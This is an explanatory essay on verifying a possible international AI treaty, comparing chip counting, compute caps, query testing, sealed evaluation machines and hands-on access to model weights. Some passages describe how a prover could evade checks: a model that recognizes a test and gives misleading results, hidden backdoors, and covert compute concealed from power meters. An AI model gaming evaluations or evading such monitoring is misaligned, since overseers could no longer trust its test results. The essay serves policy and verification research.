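# Whether verifying an AI treaty requires inspectors to have access to model weights

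## What inspectors would check, and the degrees of access to a model

Verification is the part of an international agreement that lets each party find out whether the others keep it. Nuclear treaties are the usual precedent: states report the material they hold, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency test those reports. Since about 2023 a small group of researchers has asked what the equivalent would be for artificial intelligence, should states ever agree to limit how they build or use the most powerful systems. No such treaty exists, and the methods for policing one are young. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, count only a handful of papers on verifying frontier AI between 2023 and 2025. ("Frontier" is the field's word for the most capable models of the day.)

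Verification is hard because a model's weights are both the best evidence of what it can do and among the things a rival state would most like to steal. Whether a treaty could work without giving inspectors the weights depends on what the inspectors have to find out. It also depends on what "giving" means, because people use the phrase for several different arrangements.

### Weights, code and chips

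A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. When someone types a question, the program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Engineers use the word "inference" for running an existing model in this way.

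Training sets a model's weights, which start out random. A program feeds the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this trillions of times, which for a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips months. The programs and settings that control this process are the training code. Because chips fail and runs crash, developers save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. A full set of checkpoints is a record of how the model developed.

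The weights hold the result of nearly all the spending on a model, and they can be stored in one file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who copies the file and has the code to run it can use the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. They can also train it further for purposes the developer ruled out, and they have paid for none of the original training. The developer cannot get the copy back. Training code is a separate secret. A thief who takes only the code still needs the chips and months of computing to train a model, but the code shows how the training was done, which helps with the next model as well as this one.

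If an inspector's notebook leaked, a rival might learn that a site holds 10,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second (the numbers are invented). Ninety days are about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, so the rival could calculate that the site did at most 10^4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6, or roughly 7.8 × 10^25, floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit for measuring computation, or "compute") in that time. An intelligence service would like to have that figure because it puts an upper limit on what the site could have trained. But unlike leaked model weights, the figure can't be run or used to build a product.

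Baker and colleagues also distinguish between reporting what a company's chips are doing, which would reveal its core intellectual property (the weights and algorithms), and reporting which chips it owns, which would be of little direct use to a competitor. The worst risk they identify in the second kind of report is that an enemy might use a list of data centers to pick targets, but they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite that risk. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board is slightly more cautious, warning in *Verification of Frontier AI* that even basic facts such as location and computing capacity could inadvertently reveal other information that a state regards as strategic.

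Still, the board recommends starting with chips, as much because they are easier to find as for reasons of secrecy. Frontier training requires huge numbers of them, they sit in large buildings where they can be counted, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Data, algorithms and weights are easy to copy and share, which makes weights hard for owners to protect and hard for inspectors to find. Inspectors can find a building that uses a lot of power, but they have no comparable way to search a country for a file.

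### Four things to verify

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party that must show it complies, either a company or the state that answers for its companies. The verifier is the government or international body that checks. The prover reports its chips, training runs and models in a declaration. The verifier starts from this declaration and tests whether it is true, whether it is complete, and whether what it describes is allowed.

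Baker and colleagues break this into four checks, adapted from a scheme that nuclear inspectors use. One of their example rules helps illustrate the checks. It requires developers to test any new frontier model for how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and allows them to deploy it widely only if the risk is manageable.

Under such a rule, the prover can make a false declaration. It might report that a model came from a particular training run when it did not, or that a data center was used to answer customers' questions when it was really used to train a new model. The verifier therefore has to establish that the training and use took place as declared.

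An honest declaration can also describe a violation. A company might report a model that never took the test and hope that nobody notices. The verifier therefore has to check whether the declared models, data and code comply. For this rule, that means finding out what the model can do.

The verifier also checks for undeclared work on chips it knows about. It adds up the declared uses of each known data center and compares the total with what the center's chips could have done. A large gap calls for an explanation.

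The remaining case is an undeclared data center. The paper also counts large numbers of chips spread over many places, if one owner controls them.

Passing all four checks would imply that the prover has not used large amounts of compute against the rules. In practice, each check yields only a probability, and a prover who wants to cheat will target the check it is most likely to evade, so the regime is about as good as its weakest check. A prover could also keep small violations below the thresholds of several checks at once, and these could add up to a large one. One suggested remedy is a margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the threshold that matters for the treaty.

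Access to the weights helps much more with some of these four checks than with others. It bears directly on whether a declared model is what the prover claims and whether it meets the rule. It does not help inspectors find hidden data centers, because a state could open every declared weight file to them and still have a data center it left off the list. Inspectors with a perfect count of chips, in turn, would still not know whether a declared model can help design a pathogen. Whether it is worse to miss a hidden data center or a dangerous capability depends on what the treaty limits.

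Baker and colleagues' scheme covers only "large-scale" activity, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips at work for several months. They concede that a frontier model might not need to run at scale to be dangerous. Running one copy of a model takes far less computing power than training it, and most of the methods in this literature would not detect a single running copy.

### What "access to weights" can mean

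In the scheme just described, the prover declares the model weights, training data and training code to machines, under protections that let only a small amount of information, such as a finding of compliance, reach the verifier. One could fairly say either that inspectors have the weights under this plan or that no inspector ever sees them. A scale from 0 to 6, ordered roughly by how much information passes from prover to verifier, distinguishes such cases.

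0. Nothing from the model. Inspectors walk through a data center, count the chips and compare the serial numbers with sales records. They might also interview staff. The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted, which would halt the race towards superintelligence under American and Chinese leadership, relies heavily on this sort of check: it limits the scale of training in FLOP and tracks AI chips.

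1. Metadata and telemetry. The verifier gets facts about a model or its training, such as the number of weights, the dates of a run, the electricity the chips drew and the traffic between them. In a typical inspection, officials read tamper-detecting power meters and set three months of readings against the training run that the company declared for those months. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes the limit of such meters: they cannot attest to what the computation was about.

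2. Hash commitments. A hash function boils any file down to a short string, often 64 characters. Change one weight and the string comes out completely different, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. On the first of every month a developer hands over the hash of its latest checkpoint. A year later the inspector picks one of the twelve, a computer that both sides trust recalculates the hash from the stored file, and the strings match or they don't. The inspector now knows that nobody has altered the file since. She knows nothing about what the model can do.

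3. Queries. The inspector sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, as a customer would, usually through an API (the interface by which programs talk to a model over a network). An inspection might consist of a thousand questions about dangerous biology, with specialists to grade the answers.

4. Machines use the weights in a sealed environment and release a verdict. The prover loads its encrypted weights into guarded computers, and the verifier loads its encrypted test questions. Neither can see the other's. A program that both sides read beforehand runs the test, and out comes "pass" or "fail" with a digital signature to show that the approved program produced it.

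5. Human hands-on access. Evaluators spend a fortnight at the developer's offices, on the developer's machines. They read the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and they fine-tune a copy, meaning that they train it a little further, to see whether abilities turn up that ordinary questions missed. The weights stay where they are. The evaluators go home.

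6. A copy leaves with the inspector. An international agency carries an encrypted drive to its own laboratory and tests the model there for as long as it likes.

Inspectors need the weights at degrees 4, 5 and 6, but a government could accept one of these and reject another outright. The degrees differ in whether sealed machines or human evaluators examine the weights, and in whether a copy leaves the prover's site. Once a copy leaves, its secrecy depends on the security of a building that someone else controls. Nuclear inspectors also take samples to their laboratories, but a swab doesn't hold enough material to make a bomb.

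A higher degree of access does not necessarily include the lower ones. An agency with a full copy of a model in its own laboratory still does not know how many chips the prover owns. Inspectors can combine the degrees, and some are of little use alone. A hash of the weights becomes useful when inspectors later need to check the weights against it, for example to confirm that a sealed test runs on the same ones that customers are using.

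The risk of leakage does not rise quite in step with the level of access. Querying a model gives no access to its weights, but its outputs can still leak information. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one's own model on the outputs of another. Beijing called the charge groundless. A thousand test questions fall far short of a distillation campaign, but a developer would have good reason to worry about a foreign verifier with unlimited queries.

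Queries may also show too little. Baker and colleagues give three reasons why checking the products that a company sells to the public would not be enough. Such checks miss whatever the company or state runs privately, such as a cyberattack operation. A dishonest prover might recognize the test and make the result misleading. And a verifier may need to know a model's history, such as whether someone trained away its safeguards, and the model's answers alone may not be enough to determine that.

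Degrees 4 and 5 are less distinct than the list suggests. The same paper discusses letting humans, or AI agents acting for them, work inside the protected environment and choose each test based on the last result. It adds that humans would pose more of a confidentiality problem. An AI agent that tested a model for a week and reported only one word would have done something close to hands-on evaluation, without any person seeing more than that word.

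Some of these methods are available now, and others still need research. In a pilot of something like degree 4, the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with the developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The tests used Confidential Computing, a security feature of recent chips that is supposed to keep data private even while the chip processes it. The parties in that pilot were cooperating, but Baker and colleagues expect that a hostile state could hack current versions of the technology, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board also doubts that it would hold against every state. Interviews and whistleblower programs could start fairly soon, according to the RAND paper, but both the built-in chip features and the external monitoring devices could probably be circumvented until much more research is done.

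More access does not guarantee an answer, either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify even for their developers, because the science of interpreting a model's inner workings is not good enough yet. A verifier who received the file at degree 6 would have the same difficulty.

### Where the talks stand

Governments are not close to choosing a level of access. The United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models, held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) follows their diplomacy from there to Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when the two sides agreed in principle to resume government talks, and to Xi Jinping's visit to Washington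 in September.

The September summit produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel through which each side can contact the other about AI incidents. Neither includes any provision for verification or enforcement. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, the voluntary arrangements that rivals use to avoid misreading each other, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. That seems right, since a hotline needs no inspectors and only requires the other side to answer.

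The two governments promised a further exchange by November. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must take part in any military decision that uses AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, so there is not yet a text to verify.

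The dialogue itself is a separate meeting of officials. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, dates it to the 27th, which from context means November 27. Inspection was not among the topics expected beforehand. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary based partly on conversations with people involved in the talks, lists three likely topics: a shared way of grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider circle of countries in the discussion. Bessent's forecast was slightly closer to inspection. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that he expected the two sides to swap best practices for testing advanced models before release. Each country would still test its own models and choose what to report. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the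 foreseeable future".

Work on this subject is further along outside government. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, an organization that works on international cooperation over AI risk, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve American, Chinese and European authors. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how broad aims for governing AI could become concrete claims that one country can check about another. They sort the means of checking into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary. These categories do not by themselves determine how much access inspectors have to the weights, since oversight could involve almost any degree of access. They acknowledge that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and they want the two countries to develop them through research that both can trust, with more testing and with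 the involvement of the public authorities and companies that the result would affect.

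## Four answers to whether weights are needed

Researchers disagree about how much access to a model a treaty would require. Some would limit things that inspectors can count without access to the model, such as chips and the size of training runs. Others would have inspectors query the model through an interface. A third group wants sealed machines to examine the weights and release a verdict, while some evaluators think that people have to work on the model directly. Part of the disagreement arises because each group tends to have a different kind of rule in mind, and some of the rest is about what words mean.

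### Limit what inspectors can count

Arms control negotiators have often chosen limits that they knew how to check. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground tests, which were hard to detect. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could wait outside a former missile plant and weigh the vehicles that came out, and sometimes X-ray them, but they could not go in. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite both as precedents for their draft AI treaty. The idea is to limit something that leaves physical traces, so that inspectors don't have to see the secret itself.

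*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect training runs and data centers that break agreed limits. None requires an inspector to run a model or hold its weights. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, electricity data, customs records and financial records. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. Inspectors who visit a developer might read code and training records, though possibly only enough to rule out an unauthorized run. The other two methods would build location tracking and automatic reporting of forbidden uses into the chips.

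The argument is that a state can't easily hide the chips a frontier training run needs, that the compute spent on a run is a good guide to how capable the model will be, and that capability is a good guide to danger. If all this holds, a treaty can cap compute, and inspectors can enforce the cap without learning anything about the model. The cap also applies before a model is trained, so a run it prevents leaves no weights to test, steal or hide.

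Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than developers used for some near-frontier models of 2025 (DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Owners could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so an owner using only these unmonitored chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

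By contrast, a large declared data center with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in 10^4 seconds, which is under three hours. Inspectors therefore learn very little from counting its chips, and they also need to know what the chips are doing.

For training runs in the monitored band, Scher and colleagues ask for much more than a count. Before a run starts, the state must report all the training code and data to the treaty's technical body and give the body's staff supervised access to them. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing after checking that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. They may not take storage devices away. The state must also provide checkpoints on request, including the finished model, and the technical body may test models at its own facilities. A copy of the weights could therefore leave the developer's site,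 which is the highest degree of access on the scale from 0 to 6.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they settled on capping compute, measured in FLOP, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The technical body would test permitted models to learn whether the caps are still low enough.

The draft does not settle who would end up with those models. Under Article XIII, states get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Under Article X, the technical body passes all compliance-relevant information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A checkpoint that a developer handed over could fall under either rule. A real treaty would have to specify which one prevails, and developers in both countries would probably resist handing over anything until it did.

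The plan is more cautious about the years before any caps apply. In an early stage, the United States and China would tell each other every year about the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their most consequential systems. The plan expressly excludes weights and algorithms from this exchange.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring danger from compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP would achieve in a little over four years what takes 10^24 today (3^4.2 is about 100), so training runs too small to need any approval would produce models as capable as those now at the edge of the ban. A single invention can also speed this up. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a 7.2-fold saving on its own.

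The authors accept this, so they would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors can't verify that restriction by counting, so the authors propose interviewing researchers, checking where they work, and embedding auditors in some organizations. These measures are a lot to ask of states that chose counting because it was unintrusive.

The plan also works best if no dangerous model exists yet. Scher and colleagues write that if one did, a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, and the measures would be more invasive. Writing in The Wire China in 2026, Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper already see serious cybersecurity risks in closed frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. If they are right, a cap on future training would not address the risks from models that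 companies already have.

### Question the model through an interface

People who favor testing by query argue that weights cause harm only through the instructions, code or actions that result when someone runs them. They conclude that a treaty should set rules for the model's behavior and that inspectors should check that behavior. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets outsiders use the model under conditions the developer controls, an arrangement often called structured access. The inspectors leave with a set of questions and the model's answers.

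Support for this approach comes more from everyday practice than from treaty drafting. Outside assessors of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models still mostly see only inputs and outputs, according to Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. They argue for deeper access but grant that black-box tests, which rely on queries alone, have shown promising results in identifying risks. In these tests, assessors can give a model requests it should refuse, try to talk it out of its safeguards, or see how it handles material unlike its training data.

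Compute limits weaken as training becomes more efficient, but limits checked by queries do not. An inspector who wants to know whether a model gives dangerous help with biology can ask it for that help, whether the model took 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP to train. The inspector does not need to understand how the model works. The developer can log every question, cap their number and refuse those outside the agreed subject.

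The case therefore depends on four claims: harm comes through behavior, a treaty can state which behavior is unacceptable, testers can bring out that behavior by prompting the model, and an interface reveals less than any other way of examining the model. The claim about testers is the most open to challenge, because an inspector sees only a sample of what a model might do.

Suppose an inspector draws 1,000 questions at random from a large stock of questions about pathogens, and the model answers all of them harmlessly. She can be 95% confident that it gives harmful answers to fewer than about 0.3% of the questions in that stock, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. This result is useful, but it doesn't cover a user who asks questions outside that stock, phrases them more cleverly, connects the model to laboratory software or trains it further.

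Tlaie and Farrell press the same objection. They point out that one model can behave very differently across applications, and describe black-box evaluation as mostly a matter of "asking a machine whether it is safe". A defender of queries can reply that testers can also vary the setting, give the model tools, and keep trying for months. How close that would bring testers to the worst a determined user could do is an empirical question.

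### When the weights are already public

Developers of "open-weight" models, such as DeepSeek-v4, Kimi-K2.5, gpt-oss and Gemma 4, let anyone download the weights. In The Wire China, Loke and Casper argue that this makes them an unusually promising place for the United States and China to begin cooperating. Researchers in any country can inspect and test these models and check them against a standard, without the blind trust in the other side or special infrastructure they would need for closed models.

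The US and China have each started testing open models on their own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested open models, including DeepSeek's, for unsafe behavior, using American models as a benchmark. A Chinese think tank with government ties has evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. Open models cross borders whether or not governments cooperate. China blocks Hugging Face, the largest Western site for distributing open models, yet 41% of the models that people download from it come from Chinese companies. Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group, then setting shared standards for high-risk open models, and perhaps later limiting both open and closed models.

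For published models, this removes the difficulty about weights, because inspectors can have full access to the file and the developer loses nothing by it. But the argument only applies to published models, and the most capable models are mostly unpublished. Loke and Casper themselves say that open models have consistently lagged a few months behind the closed frontier. A treaty could in theory require publication, but then any dangerous models would be available to everyone before inspectors had checked them.

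Publishing the weights also leaves some other checks undone. A weight file contains no reliable record of how much compute went into it, so verifying a cap on FLOP would still require inspectors at the data center. A downloaded copy cannot show which model a company runs for its own staff, either.

If an inspector finds something alarming in a public model, it is too late to take the model back. In their draft, Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train as of mid-2025, many of them with open weights, and they concede that no treaty could stop people from using those. They think a treaty could still prevent large modifications, so they would cap further training of older models at 10^23 FLOP.

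### Let machines examine the weights

Baker and colleagues observe that much of the verification work is the same whatever rule a treaty sets for models, data or code. The verifier has to find out which ones the prover really used, then run the relevant tests on them. The tests are meaningful only if they run on the actual model, so the plan has the prover declare its weights, preferably to machines that keep them confidential.

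Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 statement from a hardware engineering firm, comes to much the same arrangement from the other direction. The parties would agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, and would withhold everything else, including the weights, the training data, customers' data and even the evaluation questions. Amodo calls this structured transparency and gives three examples of such claims:

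- A set of chips is only running existing models, not training new ones.
- The model running on certain chips, for instance to help a company's own researchers, is a specific model that has passed certain tests.
- A training run is following agreed code and agreed data.

A verifier might settle the claim about existing models by observing how the chips behave, without access to any weights. The other two claims are harder because a device has to establish that the model on the chips is the one that passed, or compare the training run with the agreed code and data. Amodo would have equipment make these comparisons without giving inspectors the weights.

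Both proposals assume that a worthwhile treaty will contain rules about models as well as chips. They also assume that a verifier needs only answers about a model, not its weights. If a machine can work out those answers and both sides trust it, a state could learn that a rival's model had passed a weapons test while the rival revealed little else. Governments might then accept rules that they would reject if foreign inspectors had to handle the weights.

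Baker and colleagues don't want everything to depend on one machine. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, and they think that each of them, fully built, could verify compliance by itself:

1. Security features inside AI chips, which could log traces of what a chip has done for confidential analysis.
2. Taps on the network, which intercept the data that chips send one another.
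3. Sensors that measure such things as power use.
4. Whistleblower programs.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. The work of national intelligence agencies.

The plan also needs small computer clusters, which both sides can physically secure, to analyze what the taps and sensors collect. A cheater who got past one layer of verification would still face the others, some of which rely on people and don't involve weights. The plan is based on published research and 18 expert interviews, and its authors say they could outline a plausible way to address every implementation problem they found.

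The device is so far only a plausible outline, and the assumption most open to challenge is that two rival states will trust the same machine. Baker and colleagues list many of the unsolved problems. One is how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, which matters when one side distrusts the chip's supplier. Another is how to detect code and data that a prover has built to fool the checks.

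The pilots are small so far. Amodo is building one around a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with network taps and equipment for re-running declared work. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures, so its findings should be more credible than the builders' assurances. Amodo is also a builder, so it has an interest in concluding that such systems are possible.

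Even a perfect machine would check only what the parties had agreed to check. Baker and colleagues point out that although inspectors may establish beyond doubt that a model scores below some threshold on a risk test, it would take separate analysis to show that the threshold deals with the danger. If the parties choose a bad test, a sealed room can still produce a correct result, and nobody outside would be able to notice the problem.

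### Let people work on the model

The case for human evaluators begins with that last difficulty. Its thesis is the title of a 2024 conference paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*. Stephen Casper, the lead author, also recommends starting with open-weight models. The two positions are consistent because published weights give every evaluator more than black-box access.

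Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They argue that a model's behavior depends on its setting, so questions put through an interface cover only a few of the settings in which people will use it. Such tests may miss a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently, or abilities that only a little further training would bring out. Evaluators who can inspect the model's inner workings may find these dangers regardless of the setting, and even its developers may not know about them. An outside evaluator also has fewer reasons than the developer to overlook them.

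"Hands-on" covers several kinds of work. Evaluators can break a model's activations down into features that are easier to interpret, a method researchers have scaled up to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They can change the activations while the model runs and see how its answers shift, which tests whether a feature does what it seems to do. Gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly, can point to a backdoor. Evaluators can also compare a model's safety before and after fine-tuning.

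Most of these techniques require less than the full weights. Tlaie and Farrell place many of them in a middle range that they call grey-box, where the evaluator sees some of the internals, such as the activations of particular layers. Evaluators see everything only at the highest level of access.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that examining a model's internals reveals what questioning the model misses. Like the UN Scientific Advisory Board, Tlaie and Farrell acknowledge that even developers have limited insight into how their models work. They take this as a reason to give outsiders deeper access, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt how much outsiders would find.

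Fine-tuning is a more reliable test because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model's internals. If a little further training makes a harmless model dangerous, the evaluators have shown what a thief or a careless owner could do with the weights. A negative result is weaker evidence, since someone else might train the model more effectively.

Under a treaty, the evaluators might work for a foreign state, a risk that matters less in the setting Tlaie and Farrell have in mind, which is the regulation of companies, mainly in Europe. Demands for deep access have precedents there, such as the EU's rule that auditors of very large online platforms may see their source code. For AI models, Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluations on the developer's premises but consider them unfeasible for now, so they turn to remote evaluation and its risks, including theft of the model. They name nation-states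 among the serious attackers. Non-disclosure agreements, one of the safeguards they suggest, may restrain a contractor but would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service.

### How much of the disagreement is about words

The tests that Baker and colleagues propose require the weights, though no inspector would have to see them. Amodo says the parties should withhold the weights, but its example claims assume that some device can tell one model from another. The two proposals differ much more in wording than in what would happen at the data center.

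It helps to ask separately whether anything examines the weights and whether anyone from the other side can get at them.

| Approach | Does anything examine the weights? | Can outsiders get at them? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and FLOP | No | No |
| Counting, plus tests of permitted models | Yes | Yes, the treaty body's staff |
| Queries | No, the developer only runs the model | No |
| Sealed machines | Yes | No |
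| Hands-on evaluation | Yes | In part, and without needing a copy |

The positions in the last two rows are closer than their supporters suggest. Tlaie and Farrell list a level of access they call "de facto white-box", in which evaluators can indirectly run any process they like on a model without copying its parameters. If those processes ran inside a sealed environment that released only short answers, the result would be one of the options Baker and colleagues discuss, with a person choosing each test.

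A rough calculation suggests that letting an evaluator choose the tests need not expose the model's weights. A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10^12 bits. Whatever she asked, 10,000 yes-or-no answers would give her at most 10,000 bits, or about one part in 800 million of the file, which is too little to rebuild the model. But 10,000 bits can hold a page of text, and a page could describe a valuable training method. A developer might therefore let her choose the tests but insist on approving each one before it ran.

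## How the type of limit decides what must be examined

What inspectors must examine depends on what the treaty forbids. They can enforce a limit on the number of chips without learning anything about a model. If the treaty forbids models that could help someone make a pathogen, a person or a machine has to run the model and look at its answers. Most limits researchers have proposed fall between these two, and several are harder to check than they look.

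Baker and colleagues collected rules that states might one day adopt for frontier models. Some are safety rules, which would require developers to test their models at regular intervals, filter dangerous requests, or stop work on a model while its risks remained unmanageable. Others would limit models built for military purposes, make companies disclose their frontier models, or require a country to share its best model with others. The paper restates each as a rule about models, data or code. A duty to publish training compute becomes a rule about models and data, because the compute can be calculated from a model's design and the amount of training data. A duty to share one's best model becomes a claim that the answers foreign users receive come from the named model and a claim that this model outperforms the developer's others.

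Restating the rules this way means the same equipment could check most of them. But it hides which rules need evidence from inside the model, and that matters to a government deciding what foreigners may see. The table places nine possible limits on the scale of access, from 0 (nothing from the model) to 6 (a copy leaves with the inspector).

| Limit | Violation | Trace it leaves | Lowest degree of access that can expose it |
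|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per site | A site holds more chips than the cap | Buildings, power lines, sales records, the chips themselves | 0 (nothing from the model) |
| Total compute of a training run | A run uses more FLOP than the ceiling | Many chips busy for a long time; compute missing from the accounts | 0 if the chips could not have reached the ceiling; otherwise 1 (telemetry), and 4 (sealed machines) to check a declared run |
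| Halt to large-scale training | Someone starts a large new run | Chips exchanging large amounts of data for weeks | 1 |
| Data centers restricted to inference | The center's chips train a model | Traffic and power draw unlike those of inference | 1 |
| Forbidden training data or methods | A run uses a banned technique or dataset | The training code and data | 4, applied to code and data |
| Capability ceiling | A model can do more than the treaty allows | The model's answers | 3 (queries) |
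| Evaluation before release | A company releases a model that has not passed the required test | A release with no matching test record | 0 if no record exists; 2 (hashes) if the released model differs from the tested one |
| Only approved models in use | Chips run a model that is not on the list | Weights whose hash matches nothing on the list; answers an approved model would not give | 2 if inspectors can trust that the hash comes from the running model; otherwise 4 |
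| Forbidden uses | Someone uses a model, even an approved one, for a banned purpose | Users' prompts and the model's answers | 4, applied to prompts and answers |

The last column lists the access that *can* expose a violation. This is a low bar, because being confident that nobody is cheating usually takes more than the one clear case needed to catch a cheater. Hands-on evaluation and a copy of the weights do not appear in the column. Evaluators want them for more thorough testing, but some violations of the nine limits here would be found without them.

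The rows on halting training and on inference-only data centers also depend on the distinction between training and inference, which is becoming blurred. Most chips that run models can also train them, according to MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements, so inspectors cannot take an owner's word that a site does only inference. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty.) Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, which inspectors can measure. But developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, and writing that text is inference. Baker and colleagues therefore consider the distinction too coarse for most of the rules they have in mind.

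In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues sorted possible agreements by whether states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort, under pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics. They found that states could already verify agreements to pool resources toward a shared goal. States could not yet verify agreements to regulate what data centers compute, but could after the five years. Nearly every row in the table above involves this second kind of agreement, except the limit on chips, which concerns what a state owns.

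### A cap on chips

Suppose a treaty limits each site to 50,000 H100s or their equivalent and requires each state to declare every site with more than 16. A state breaks the treaty if a declared site holds 60,000, or if it fails to declare a site with more than 16.

To verify a cap on chip ownership, inspectors count the chips at the declared site and look for undeclared sites with satellites, sales records and informants. Model weights would not help with either task. Baker and colleagues reach the same result from their four checks. Besides the declarations, a verifier needs only one of the four, the search for undeclared clusters. The state's compliance doesn't depend on what the chips are doing, so nobody has to verify claims about their use.

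In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that as limits get tighter, the first part of enforcement to fail is the search for existing undeclared chips, because a small facility looks like any other building. The other two parts are keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules and bringing newly made chips under monitoring. According to a source they cite, satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and might miss smaller ones. Missing them is a problem if chips are limited because of what they could train. At 10^15 operations a second each, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft allows any training run, in about 28 hours.

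The cap on chips is easy to check because it applies regardless of what the chips are used for. But a site with 50,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for more than a thousand runs at the draft's limit. A chip cap alone would have to be about 32 H100s to keep a site below 10^24 FLOP a year. Any treaty that lets companies keep large data centers but limits what they train there needs a second rule.

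### A ceiling on training compute

The MIRI draft contains such a rule, a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. In principle, inspectors can verify it without examining a model, because the amount of compute depends on how many chips ran and for how long. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the limit, so nothing run on them for a year could exceed it.

At a large site, the same arithmetic can't show whether the developer stayed under the ceiling. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The developer might declare one training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the ceiling and about 1% of that capacity, and say that the chips spent the rest of the quarter answering customers' questions or standing idle. Inspectors would then have to find out whether the declared run was really that small and whether the remaining capacity was used for an undeclared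 run.

Power meters are the obvious instrument, but recent measurements suggest that they are not enough. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a verifier could fail to rule out from power records when the prover is trying to deceive. In the worst case, this was 1.16 times the site's declared capacity, so the readings ruled out nothing useful. An adversary who kept energy use matched to the declaration could still hide at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. With other restrictions added, including letting the verifier re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059 at best.

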